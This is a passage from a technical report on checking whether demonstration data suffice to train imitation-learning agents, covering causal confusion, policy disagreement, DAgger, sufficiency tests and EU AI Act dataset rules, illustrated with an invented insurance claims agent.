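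Pairwise coverage would expose the gap if both signs were on the checker's list of factors, but a claims file contains hundreds of details and the list will include only a few of them. With k yes-or-no details there are 2^k combinations, and if the demonstrations contain m of them, 2^(2^k − m) rules fit the demonstrations. Here k and m are both 2, so four rules fit. A third detail would raise the number to 64 if the files still contained only two combinations. Most of those rules would be implausible, and learning algorithms tend to favour simple ones, but the expert's rule isn't always the simplest.

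### Copying an effect instead of a cause

Some details predict the expert's action because they result from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard hidden. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks match the recorded driving closely, but the one that sees the light learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts this network to start braking.

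Claims files can contain similar misleading cues. If the insurer's software adds an investigation number as soon as a handler refers a claim, an agent may learn to identify suspicious claims by that number, which new claims don't have.

The expert's previous action is an especially easy cue for a policy to rely on. Suppose a one-minute drive, recorded ten times a second, includes one two-second stretch of braking. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, so it matches 598 of the 600 steps, or 99.7%. But in a rollout, the policy would repeat its own previous action instead of the expert's, so it would never start braking.

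De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained one set of policies with the expert's previous action among the inputs (in the games, as a small symbol on the screen) and another without it. Both sets used the same demonstrations and type of network, and all the policies had almost no error on held-out steps. Policies without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the extra input had lower error on held-out steps but scored worse when they played.

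The paper also reprints results from another team's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two policies received the car's recent path as input.

| Measure | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity; lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

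The policy that did worse on the recordings did better on all three driving measures. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so their exact ratio means little.

The problem has persisted. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still act on the current observation alone, because adding earlier observations often makes them worse. This is partly because policies copy past actions, but they can also pick up irrelevant patterns from a long history. The surroundings can mislead a policy too. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other, but its performance dropped drastically after a mild change in its environment.

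Deleting the suspect input may not be enough. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight controller that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the controller relied on the measured velocity instead, which contains much the same information. Similarly, if an insurer removed the investigation number, its agent might rely on a letter that the software sends after every referral.

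### Equal test scores and different behaviour

In the brake-light example, the misleading cue improves the score on held-out recordings, so training favours it. Often, though, both cues fit the data equally well, and which one the system uses depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

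One study trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. It also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model that had already been trained on a much bigger collection of images. All the copies were tested on ordinary held-out images, on distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The study used the standard deviation to measure how much accuracy varied between copies.

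| Test images | Smaller model: average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Larger model: average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Accuracy varied about 24 times as much between copies of the smaller model on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was little or no help in predicting its accuracy on distorted ones. Two copies of the larger model gave different answers for 9.4% of ordinary images in the categories shared with ObjectNet, and for 25.3% of ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to differ.

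The same thing happened with medical images. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. The set from the new camera was smaller (287 images, compared with 3,712), but random variation due to its size was unlikely to explain the difference.

A language experiment is closer to the insurer's situation. Copies of a model that works out which person a pronoun refers to were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about which professions employ women. Two claims agents with the same test score could differ in how much weight they give a customer's occupation.

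These experiments used classifiers, not systems that act over many steps, but behaviour cloning trains a policy in much the same way.

### Finding where the policies disagree

If training on the same demonstrations can produce different policies by chance, a checker can train several and use the cases where they disagree to choose questions for the expert.

1. Train several policies on the same demonstrations. Vary the random numbers, the underlying model and the inputs each policy can see.
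2. Keep those that do about equally well on held-out demonstrations.
3. Run them on a large set of cases without recorded answers, including real cases and edited ones.
4. Rank the cases by how much the policies disagree.
5. Ask an expert what to do in the highest-ranked cases, without revealing the policies' answers.
6. Add the expert's answers to the demonstrations, retrain and repeat with fresh cases until little disagreement remains.

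Two questions are enough to tell the four referral rules apart. If the expert would refer a claim with new bank details and an old policy, only "bank details changed" and "either is true" remain. If she also wouldn't refer a claim with unchanged bank details and a recent policy, only "bank details changed" remains. Drawing claims at random would be much slower. If each of these combinations occurs in 1.5% of claims, the insurer would need about 200 random claims for a 95% chance of seeing any particular one.

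De Haan and colleagues rank cases by the average distance between each policy's probabilities and the probabilities of all the policies combined. For a case x, the score is

D(x) = average over policies π of Σ π(a|x) × ln[π(a|x) / m(a|x)]

where the sum covers all possible actions a, and m is the average of the policies. Suppose one agent would refer a claim with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the score is 0.37. If both would refer it with probability 0.5, the average is the same but the score is 0. A zero score with both agents unsure may mean that handlers themselves differ, or that the file lacks something they knew. That needs a different remedy, such as recording the phone call.

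De Haan and colleagues got policies that rely on different cues by training one network with a random subset of its inputs hidden each time. The network could then act as a separate policy for every subset. They asked the expert about the cases where these policies disagreed most and looked for the subset whose policy best matched her answers. In both control tasks, this method identified the true causes of the expert's actions. It also earned more reward than DAgger, an older method of querying the expert, while asking far fewer questions.

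Judging candidate policies by how well they agreed with the expert didn't work in the Atari games. The researchers think agreement is an imperfect measure of playing well, since some mistakes do much more harm than others. Running the policies and keeping the inputs used by those with higher scores did work. An insurer would struggle to copy that approach, because it may take months to discover a wrong payment.

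*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting situation of each run and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide, without asking the expert anything. The method worked in two simple simulated tasks, but it can also hide some useful inputs.

Checkers can also train models to perform alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere, using a method described in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022). The more such models the method can produce, the less the data determine what to do in new cases. According to the paper, a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident, so an insurer shouldn't simply keep whichever agent handles one unusual test best.

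### Why several policies can agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement between agents reveals only the cases they handle differently. If all the fraud files involve cars, every agent may learn that home claims are never suspicious. They would all pay the claim for a staged burglary, so its disagreement score would be close to zero and nobody would ask the expert about it.

Adding more agents helps only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each of five agents would pay one in five claims for staged burglaries. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five would pay the same staged claim only about once in 3,000 cases. But if a shared gap in the demonstrations causes the mistakes, all five could pay it in one case in five.

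D'Amour and colleagues mention a real network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks also helped on held-out images, so retraining with different random numbers would probably not have removed this reliance. Hiding part of the input, as de Haan and colleagues did, is a better test. Networks given images with and without the ink would probably produce different diagnoses, but the test would reveal this only if somebody thought to hide the ink.

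To look for shared mistakes, the checker should send the expert some cases on which all the policies agree. If she reviews 300 of these at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate across all such cases is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For the insurer, that could still mean mistakes on hundreds of claims a year, so some of the cases she reviews should come from classes where mistakes are expensive.

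### Asking about the situations the learner reaches

A list of cases without answers may leave out the situations an agent gets into through its own mistakes. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by letting the learner act while the expert supplies the right actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

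*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop. A mixture of the expert and the learner controls each run:

behaviour = β × expert + (1 − β) × learner

The expert supplies an action for every situation the run reaches, whoever was in control. The learner retrains on these pairs and all the earlier data, and the next round begins, usually with a smaller β. In the invented example, the agent would process test claims with payments blocked. If it approved a fraudulent payment at step 4, a handler would write down what to do at step 5, and the dataset would gain its first example of stopping a mistaken payment.

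Li and colleagues used a method of this kind to get the software-repair results described in the first section. The worst-case limit on expert queries still applies when a single wrong step ends the run.

DAgger can also supply actions that the original recordings lacked. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), people demonstrated tasks using equipment that recorded positions and contact but not robot actions. The robot learned roughly how to move from these recordings, but they couldn't fully determine its actions during complicated contact, so people corrected it while it worked.

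The method is harder to use with physical robots. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that letting a half-trained robot act while the expert lacks full control is risky. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that constant switching between expert and policy makes the system oscillate, so good corrections are hard to give. A popular variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take over, but someone must watch each robot continuously. Long takeovers can also move the robot far from the situations it would have reached by itself.

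Newer systems decide for themselves when to call for help, using different signals:

- ThriftyDAgger, as Gao and colleagues explain, calls the expert when several policies disagree or when the task seems unlikely to succeed.
- *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a separate model that estimates how well the task is progressing.
- The force-aware system compares the force it predicted with the force it measures, so one person can supervise several robots.

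*TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of the handover as a key factor in how useful the corrections are, and uses feedback from the expert to adjust it.

A system that requests help only when its policies disagree won't request it when they all make the same mistake. The original DAgger avoids this problem because the expert labels every situation the learner reaches, but the learner can only reach situations that follow from the starting cases. If no test claim involves a staged burglary, for example, the handler never gets to correct the learner's response to one.

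### Collecting demonstrations where the policy fails

The method in *AdaDemo* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) requires less of the expert because it needs only demonstrations that begin at the start of a task. This is useful because some mistakes can't be corrected. For example, a demonstrator can stack cups that are standing on a table but may be unable to continue once one has fallen off.

For each task, the method runs the current policy from random starting positions. Whenever the policy fails, an expert demonstrates the task from the same position. This continues until the policy has succeeded a set number of times, E. If its success rate is s, the expected number of new demonstrations is E/s − E. With E set to 20, a task with 80% success gets about 5 new demonstrations, and one with 20% success gets about 80. A cap keeps the process from running indefinitely on tasks the policy almost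 never completes.

Mu and colleagues tested this in simulation on 18 tasks for a robot arm and four for a robot hand. They compared it with collecting the same number of demonstrations for every task.

| Tasks and method | Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, at the start | 20 | 51.9% |
| Arm, AdaDemo after two rounds | 91 | 61.2% |
| Arm, AdaDemo after three rounds | 191 | 64.1% |
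| Arm, equal collection after three rounds | 200 | 60.4% |
| Hand, at the start | 20 | 45.6% |
| Hand, AdaDemo after four rounds | 997 | 68.2% |
| Hand, AdaDemo after five rounds | 2,994 | 71.8% |
| Hand, equal collection after five rounds | 3,000 | 67.4% |

AdaDemo did better with half as many demonstrations for the arm and a third as many for the hand. Most of the arm's gain came from choosing starting positions where the policy had failed. Collecting more demonstrations for the harder tasks without choosing the starting positions raised average success only from 60.4% to 61.0%.

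The averages don't show that success fell on some tasks. Success at sliding a block fell from 56% to 17% under AdaDemo and to 13% under equal collection. Mu and colleagues suspect that learning the harder tasks interfered with the easier ones. Success at placing cups stayed at about 1%, which they attribute to the limits of the model. The comparison also doesn't account for the resources used in all the trial runs.

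For a checker, AdaDemo's main limitations are that it needs a way to recognise success and draws starting positions only from the task's usual range. In claims handling, an agent that pays a claim for a staged burglary appears to have closed the file successfully, so AdaDemo wouldn't request a demonstration.

### Searching for failures before deployment

Other recent work deliberately tests policies on cases harder than the usual range. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes small changes to an object's shape until a policy fails. It found severe failures in grasping, precise insertion and drawer opening that standard tests had missed. In tests on real robots, shapes found in simulation also caused trouble for the grasping and insertion policies.

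*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video-generating model to add hazards to a scene and predict what the robot would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. This kind of test works even if no demonstration contains such scenes, but someone has to choose the hazards. The video model could also get the physics wrong, so the failures it finds need confirmation.

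A test can be too hard to show which skill a policy is missing. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), seven robot policies all scored 0% on 68 scenarios, which shows only that they aren't ready for those conditions. The same study found that one trained model was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another, so the demonstrations alone can't explain the failure.

A search also covers only the changes its designers include. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that some conditions may be difficult or impossible to anticipate.

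### A test for having enough demonstrations

The methods described so far compare policies. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compare the goals the expert might have had. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and expresses it as a reward for each situation. Infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy (Brown and Niekum, 2019, *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Many of them lead to the same behaviour, so the differences between them matter only when they would make the learner act badly.

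Trinh and colleagues call a set of demonstrations D sufficient when

P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

Regret is how much worse the learned policy does than the best possible one, judged by the expert's true goal. The user chooses the largest acceptable regret, ε, and the required confidence, α. The test works as follows:

1. Describe each situation by a list of features, φ, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ. Each possible goal is then a set of weights w.
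2. After each demonstration, work out how probable each set of weights is. The model assumes that the expert chooses action a in situation s with probability e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s,b)), where Q is the total reward that would follow under those weights and the sum covers all available actions b. A larger β means a more reliable expert.
3. Draw many sets of weights at random according to these probabilities.
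4. Find the best policy for the most probable weights. This is the policy under test.
5. Calculate its regret under each of the drawn goals.
6. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest and find a value that should exceed a share α of them, with some allowance for the limited number of draws.
7. Stop collecting if that value is at most ε. Otherwise, request another demonstration.

Suppose β is 2. A referral is worth 1 and a payment 0 if a handler mainly wants to stop fraud, and the values are reversed if she mainly wants to close files quickly. The probability of a referral is then 0.88 under the first goal and 0.12 under the second. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one referral raises the probability that she wants to stop fraud to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%.

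The regret is on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a policy that acts at random:

regret = (V_best − V_agent) / (V_best − V_random)

Here V is the expected total reward under the goal in question. Suppose an insurer's demonstrations leave three possible goals.

| Possible goal (invented figures) | Probability | Best policy | Agent | Random policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
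| Avoid paying fraudulent claims | 90% | 100 | 98 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Also avoid delaying honest claims | 7% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Put customers in hardship first | 3% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 |

The two goals with the lowest regret account for 97% of the probability, so the agent's regret is at most 0.25 with 95% confidence. The demonstrations would be sufficient for a threshold of 0.3 but not for 0.1. Allowing for the limited number of draws can change the result. With 1,000 draws in these proportions, the method uses the 961st smallest regret, which is 0.25. With 100 draws, it uses the 99th smallest, which is 0.75, and the agent would need more demonstrations.

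The test doesn't measure how bad the remaining 5% could be. If the third goal had a regret of 0.99, the 95% limit would still be 0.25. An insurer worried about rare but serious errors should choose a higher α and look at the worst goals individually.

### How well the test performed

Trinh and colleagues compared their test with two simpler stopping rules. The convergence rule stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for a set number of demonstrations. The validation-set rule sets aside some demonstrations at regular intervals and stops when the policy matches all of them. They ran the comparison on four simulated tasks: moving around a grid, driving, landing a spacecraft and steering a robot past lava.

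The sufficiency test was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule at identifying when regret was low enough, but not significantly more accurate than the validation-set rule. It needed fewer demonstrations than the validation-set rule on both kinds of task. It also needed fewer than the convergence rule on the landing and lava tasks, where positions vary continuously, but somewhat more on the grid and driving tasks.

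Older mathematical guarantees are far less practical. One of them required about 65,000 demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 0.5 on a set of grid tasks, and about 1.6 million to guarantee at most 0.1.

In a small experiment, the test stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were poor. In another experiment, on the grid and driving tasks, the learner selected the situation with the highest limit on regret for the next demonstration. This reduced the share of situations that needed demonstrations by about 13%.

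Eleven people then taught simulated agents on the grid and driving tasks, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. They rated each final policy from 1 to 5.

| Task and measure | Sufficiency test | Convergence | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
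| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings weren't. On average, 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the driving demonstrations were poor, which suggests that the test can work despite ordinary human mistakes. However, the threshold was a regret of 0.3, or 30% of the difference between perfect and random behaviour. An agent with that much regret might be fine in a game but would be a poor choice for approving payments.

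*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method that infers the limits an expert respects rather than the expert's goal. The method also determines whether the demonstrations are sufficient, and it could suit rules such as never paying before an identity check.

### What the test assumes

The learner has to know every feature that matters to the expert. In the simulations, the researchers chose the features and built the rewards from them, so this was true by design. An insurer might list the amount, the delay and the probability of fraud but omit the customer's hardship.

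The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a recent policy and new bank details are each harmless alone but worrying together. If the sum gives neither sign any weight, it gives the pair none either. A feature for "both signs are present" solves this, but someone has to think of adding it, so the assumption can fail when the list of features leaves out a combination that matters.

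The simulated demonstrations came from situations chosen uniformly at random from the grid, whereas real claims are spread much less evenly across types. The calculation in the second step doesn't require uniform sampling, and participants in the user study chose their own situations. But the evidence that a few demonstrations can be enough comes from small tasks in which nothing important was rare.

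Like an overall success rate, regret is an average over the situations where a run can start, so it can hide poor handling of fraud. If fraud is 2% of the starting cases, an agent that loses half the achievable value on fraud but handles everything else perfectly could have an overall regret of only 0.01. The insurer should therefore run the test separately for each class.

Working out the rewards that follow an action requires either a model of how customers respond or a lot of practice. The test also assumes that the learner knows what the expert was able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves that a robot that overestimates a person's abilities can become completely confident in the wrong goal. For example, a person with an unsteady hand may spill a cup of coffee she is carrying, and a robot that assumes she could have kept it level may conclude that she wanted to spill it. An agent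 could similarly conclude that a handler wanted to pay small suspicious claims, when the handler paid them because no investigator was free.

### How a missing feature creates false confidence

The sufficiency test spreads probability only over the goals that the model can express. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) makes the general point that methods of this kind compare hypotheses without checking whether any of them is right. If the expert's real goal is absent, the probabilities of the other goals still add up to 100%.

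Sometimes the problem is visible in the data. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people taught a robot arm how to move near a person and a laptop. When nothing in the robot's model could explain what they did, all its hypotheses fitted about equally badly and its confidence stayed low. But when a person tried to teach the robot to stay away from her body, and its model included only the distance to the laptop, the robot inferred that she wanted it to avoid the laptop. The two distances were correlated, so each further demonstration increased its confidence in the wrong goal.

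Suppose the handlers in the invented claims files referred the 20 frauds because the callers sounded coached, which the files don't record. All 20 claims came by phone. If each file is 1.5 times as probable when phone claims deserve extra suspicion as when they don't, the 20 files multiply the odds that they do by 1.5^20, or about 3,300. The agent would become almost certain that phone claims deserve extra suspicion, its estimated regret would be low, and the test would stop data collection. More files of the same kind would only make the agent more confident.

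The same error can occur when people compare runs instead of giving demonstrations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes research on three robot tasks in which the learner inferred the wrong goal even from many comparisons.

A checker can look for missing features by testing how well the most probable goal predicts the expert's held-out actions. Poor predictions suggest that a feature is missing, but good ones are only weak evidence that none is, because a feature correlated with the missing one can predict just as well. To tell which of the two the expert responds to, the checker needs cases where only one is present, such as an ordinary phone claim from an uncoached caller or an online claim from a coached fraudster.

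### Cases that only an expert would propose

A model can only rank the cases it is given, but an expert can think of cases that no model would flag as doubtful. Asking experts for such cases is often easier than asking them for rules, because when they describe their work, they leave out much of what they do.

Brown and Niekum explain that an expert can teach efficiently because a teacher already knows the goal and can choose examples that rule out the alternatives, whereas a learner has to search for the goal by asking questions. In their example, a person crosses a small grid with one grey square. A path that never comes near the grey square doesn't show whether grey squares are worse than white ones, but a path that starts beside it and goes the long way round shows that they are. In the user study, people's demonstrations satisfied the sufficiency test with over 60% fewer examples than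 random demonstrations had in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative examples.

People also perform a task differently when they are teaching it than when they are just doing it, according to earlier research that Brown and Niekum cite. The insurer's 1,000 files record ordinary work, so nobody chose them to exclude a mistaken rule.

One practical method is to ask investigators for pairs of cases that differ in one detail:

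- For a detail that should change the action, the expert might write two burglary claims that are identical except that one customer bought the policy after the date of the burglary.
- For a detail that shouldn't, she might remove the investigation number from a suspicious file or change the customer's occupation.

If an agent treats the first pair alike or the second pair differently, it is probably following the wrong cue. Recording where an expert looks can also help show which details she uses. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze in training to direct a policy towards the parts of an image that matter. Gaze is a useful hint but not proof, because people may look at things that don't affect their decision.

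The experts should write their cases before they see any of the agents' answers, and at least some of the experts should be people who didn't supply the demonstrations. Suppose two investigators each write 30 cases independently. Five agents agree on the same wrong answer to 8 of one investigator's cases and 6 of the other's. Four of these mistakes appear on both lists, which leaves ten distinct mistakes. Ranking cases by how much the agents disagree would have found none of them, because the agents agreed each time.

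The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes are still unknown. The second investigator found four of the eight mistakes the first had found. If she finds half of all such mistakes, and she found six, there are about 12 in total. The two investigators found ten between them, so about two are still unknown. This estimate is probably too low, because colleagues tend to think of the same tricks and miss the same ones.

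## What regulators ask for and how an outside assessor can check it

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets quality requirements for the datasets that providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the developers, use for training, validation and testing. Judged against what the system is meant to do, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and without errors "to the best extent possible". The quoted wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

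"To the best extent possible" softens only the last two requirements. A provider doesn't need a perfectly complete dataset, but it does need one as complete as it could reasonably make it. Data that are irrelevant or insufficiently representative get no such allowance, although the article puts no number on "sufficiently". If the article applied to the invented claims dataset, an assessor might read it like this:

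| Requirement | Meaning for a demonstration dataset | Possible problem in the invented claims files |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The demonstrations show work the system will do | Added pet insurance claims that the agent will never handle |
| Sufficiently representative | The mix is close enough to the target distribution | Fraud is 2% of the files but 10% of real work |
| Free of errors | The labels and recorded actions are right | The handler paid six suspected frauds before referring them |
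| Complete | No part of the skill that matters is absent | No file shows a staged burglary |
| Suited to the setting | The data reflect the places, people and functions involved | Disputed claims are all in English |

Providers must also examine where their data came from, what assumptions lie behind it, and whether there is enough of it. They must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A provider can therefore leave out a gap it judges harmless, so an assessor should ask which gaps it considered and dismissed.

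The article also lets a provider meet the quality requirements with a combination of datasets. An insurer could argue that its language model had already learned about staged burglaries from other text. The insurer should have to give evidence for this, because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's original training data.

### Which systems fall under Article 10

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of whether it learned from demonstrations. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification* describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services.

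An agent that learned from recordings of recruiters to screen job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that learned from recordings of programmers to repair software normally wouldn't. Some listed uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, are exempt, but ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

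The hypothetical claims agent probably falls outside Article 10. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. The agent may well profile customers, but profiling only removes an exemption; it doesn't add a use to the list. An agent trained on recordings of staff pricing health policies would be high-risk.

Robots are harder to classify because they also fall under product laws. The 2024 Act left cars and aircraft largely to their own sectors' rules, so Article 10 doesn't apply directly to a self-driving car. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the Act and also changes the machinery and aviation regulations. A maker of factory robots should check the amended machinery rules before assuming that Article 10 applies in full.

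The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

### What the standards and guidance add

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific guidance that providers can follow. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system built to such a standard gets a legal presumption of conformity, provided the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal.

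The dataset standard, EN 18284, is still a draft. It is meant to provide metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters hoped to submit it to the Commission by 15 June. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development in July.

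Davenport (2025), the working group's convenor, outlined an earlier draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use, but his outline gives no thresholds. One topic was the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that test cases shouldn't be reworded copies of training cases.

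The draft also has to pass a public enquiry. If the result is positive, the standards bodies may skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. The first edition could therefore contain weaknesses reviewers have already pointed out. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several AI Act standards may not arrive until April 2027 and the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case they are late.

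A buyer could mistake compliance with EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, for evidence about data. The standard missed the required level of approval in its public enquiry, which drew 1,288 comments, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that compliance gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. A provider could follow the standard carefully and still have no demonstrations of home fraud.

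The international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality is already available. Part 2 contains a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*, 2024). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, but its scope explicitly excludes detailed methods and metrics (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024). Part 4 covers the data quality process, including how to label training data (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2024).

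Spain's AI supervision agency gives more practical advice in a non-binding guide, last revised before the 2026 amendment. AESIA (2025) recommends that a provider:

1. Choose the quality dimensions that matter for each item of data, such as completeness, consistency or representativeness.
2. Define a metric for each one and the level it must reach.
3. Run the checks, preferably where the data originate.
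4. Report the results, with dates and the people responsible.
5. Rank the faults by how much they affect the system, and plan how to fix them.

The guide also warns against relying on a single source of data.

Its worked example uses "completeness" in a narrower sense than this report does. For an AI system that recommends promotions, the completeness check tests whether fields such as an employee's status and joining date are filled in, and the required level can be 100%. All 1,000 invented claims files could pass such a check even if none described a staged burglary. An assessor who sees a completeness figure of 100% should find out whether it refers to filled fields or to parts of the skill.

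| Text | Does it define measures? | Who decides what level is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | No | The provider, who must be able to justify it |
| Draft EN 18284 | Planned | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Yes | The organisation, according to its own objectives |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | No detailed ones | The organisation |
| AESIA's guide | It offers examples | The provider |

### How automated driving judges representativeness

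Engineers in automated driving have worked on this problem for longer, but they haven't settled on a pass mark either. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main standards and methods. ISO 34503 separates the operational design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of real conditions the vehicle may encounter. The paper assesses representativeness only where the two overlap, so a condition outside the design domain doesn't count, however common it is on the route.

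Assessors usually divide driving conditions into categories, such as rain on an urban road at night, and compare how often each occurs in the test scenarios and in real driving. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for well-defined coverage of the domain. It leaves the boundaries between categories, such as where light traffic becomes heavy, to other standards or expert judgement.

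One earlier framework takes the real frequencies from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Other methods compare test drives or generated scenarios with recorded traffic. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that these methods treat the reference data as the truth, even when there is little of it.

Their own Bayesian method combines the data with prior expectations and reports a range. Applied to claims, it would work like this:

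1. Divide the situations into categories that both the dataset and real work can be sorted into.
2. Write down the share y that experts expect each category to have, and a strength s, which is the number of real observations their opinion is worth.
3. Sort n real cases and count the number k in each category.
4. Estimate each category's real share as (s × y + k) / (s + n).
5. Add up the absolute differences between these estimates and the dataset's shares, and halve the total. The result, called the total variation distance, is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the two have no category in common.
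6. Repeat with the lowest and highest plausible values of s, and report both distances.

Suppose the insurer's experts expect 80% routine claims, 15% disputed claims and 5% fraud. A reference sample has 70%, 20% and 10%, while the demonstrations have 90%, 8% and 2%.

| Real claims sampled (invented figures) | Distance if the experts' opinion is worth 10 claims | Distance if it is worth 100 claims |
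|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With more real claims, the experts' opinion matters less and the range narrows. A distance of 0.20 means that the share of some group of claims, here routine claims, differs by 20 percentage points between the dataset and real work.

The range of 0.13 to 0.18 shows how much the answer depends on the strength of the experts' opinion, but not how much it depends on which claims happened to be sampled. With 50 claims, the true share of routine claims could easily be 13 points higher or lower than the sample's, so the range understates the uncertainty about the dataset.

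Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on 1,600 synthetic driving scenarios in 32 categories. They deliberately oversampled difficult conditions but found a distance of only 0.001 to 0.005. Their settings imply that adverse weather makes up about 38% of the scenarios, versus 30% in the assumed baseline. Comparing the scenarios with that baseline alone would have given a distance of at least 0.08.

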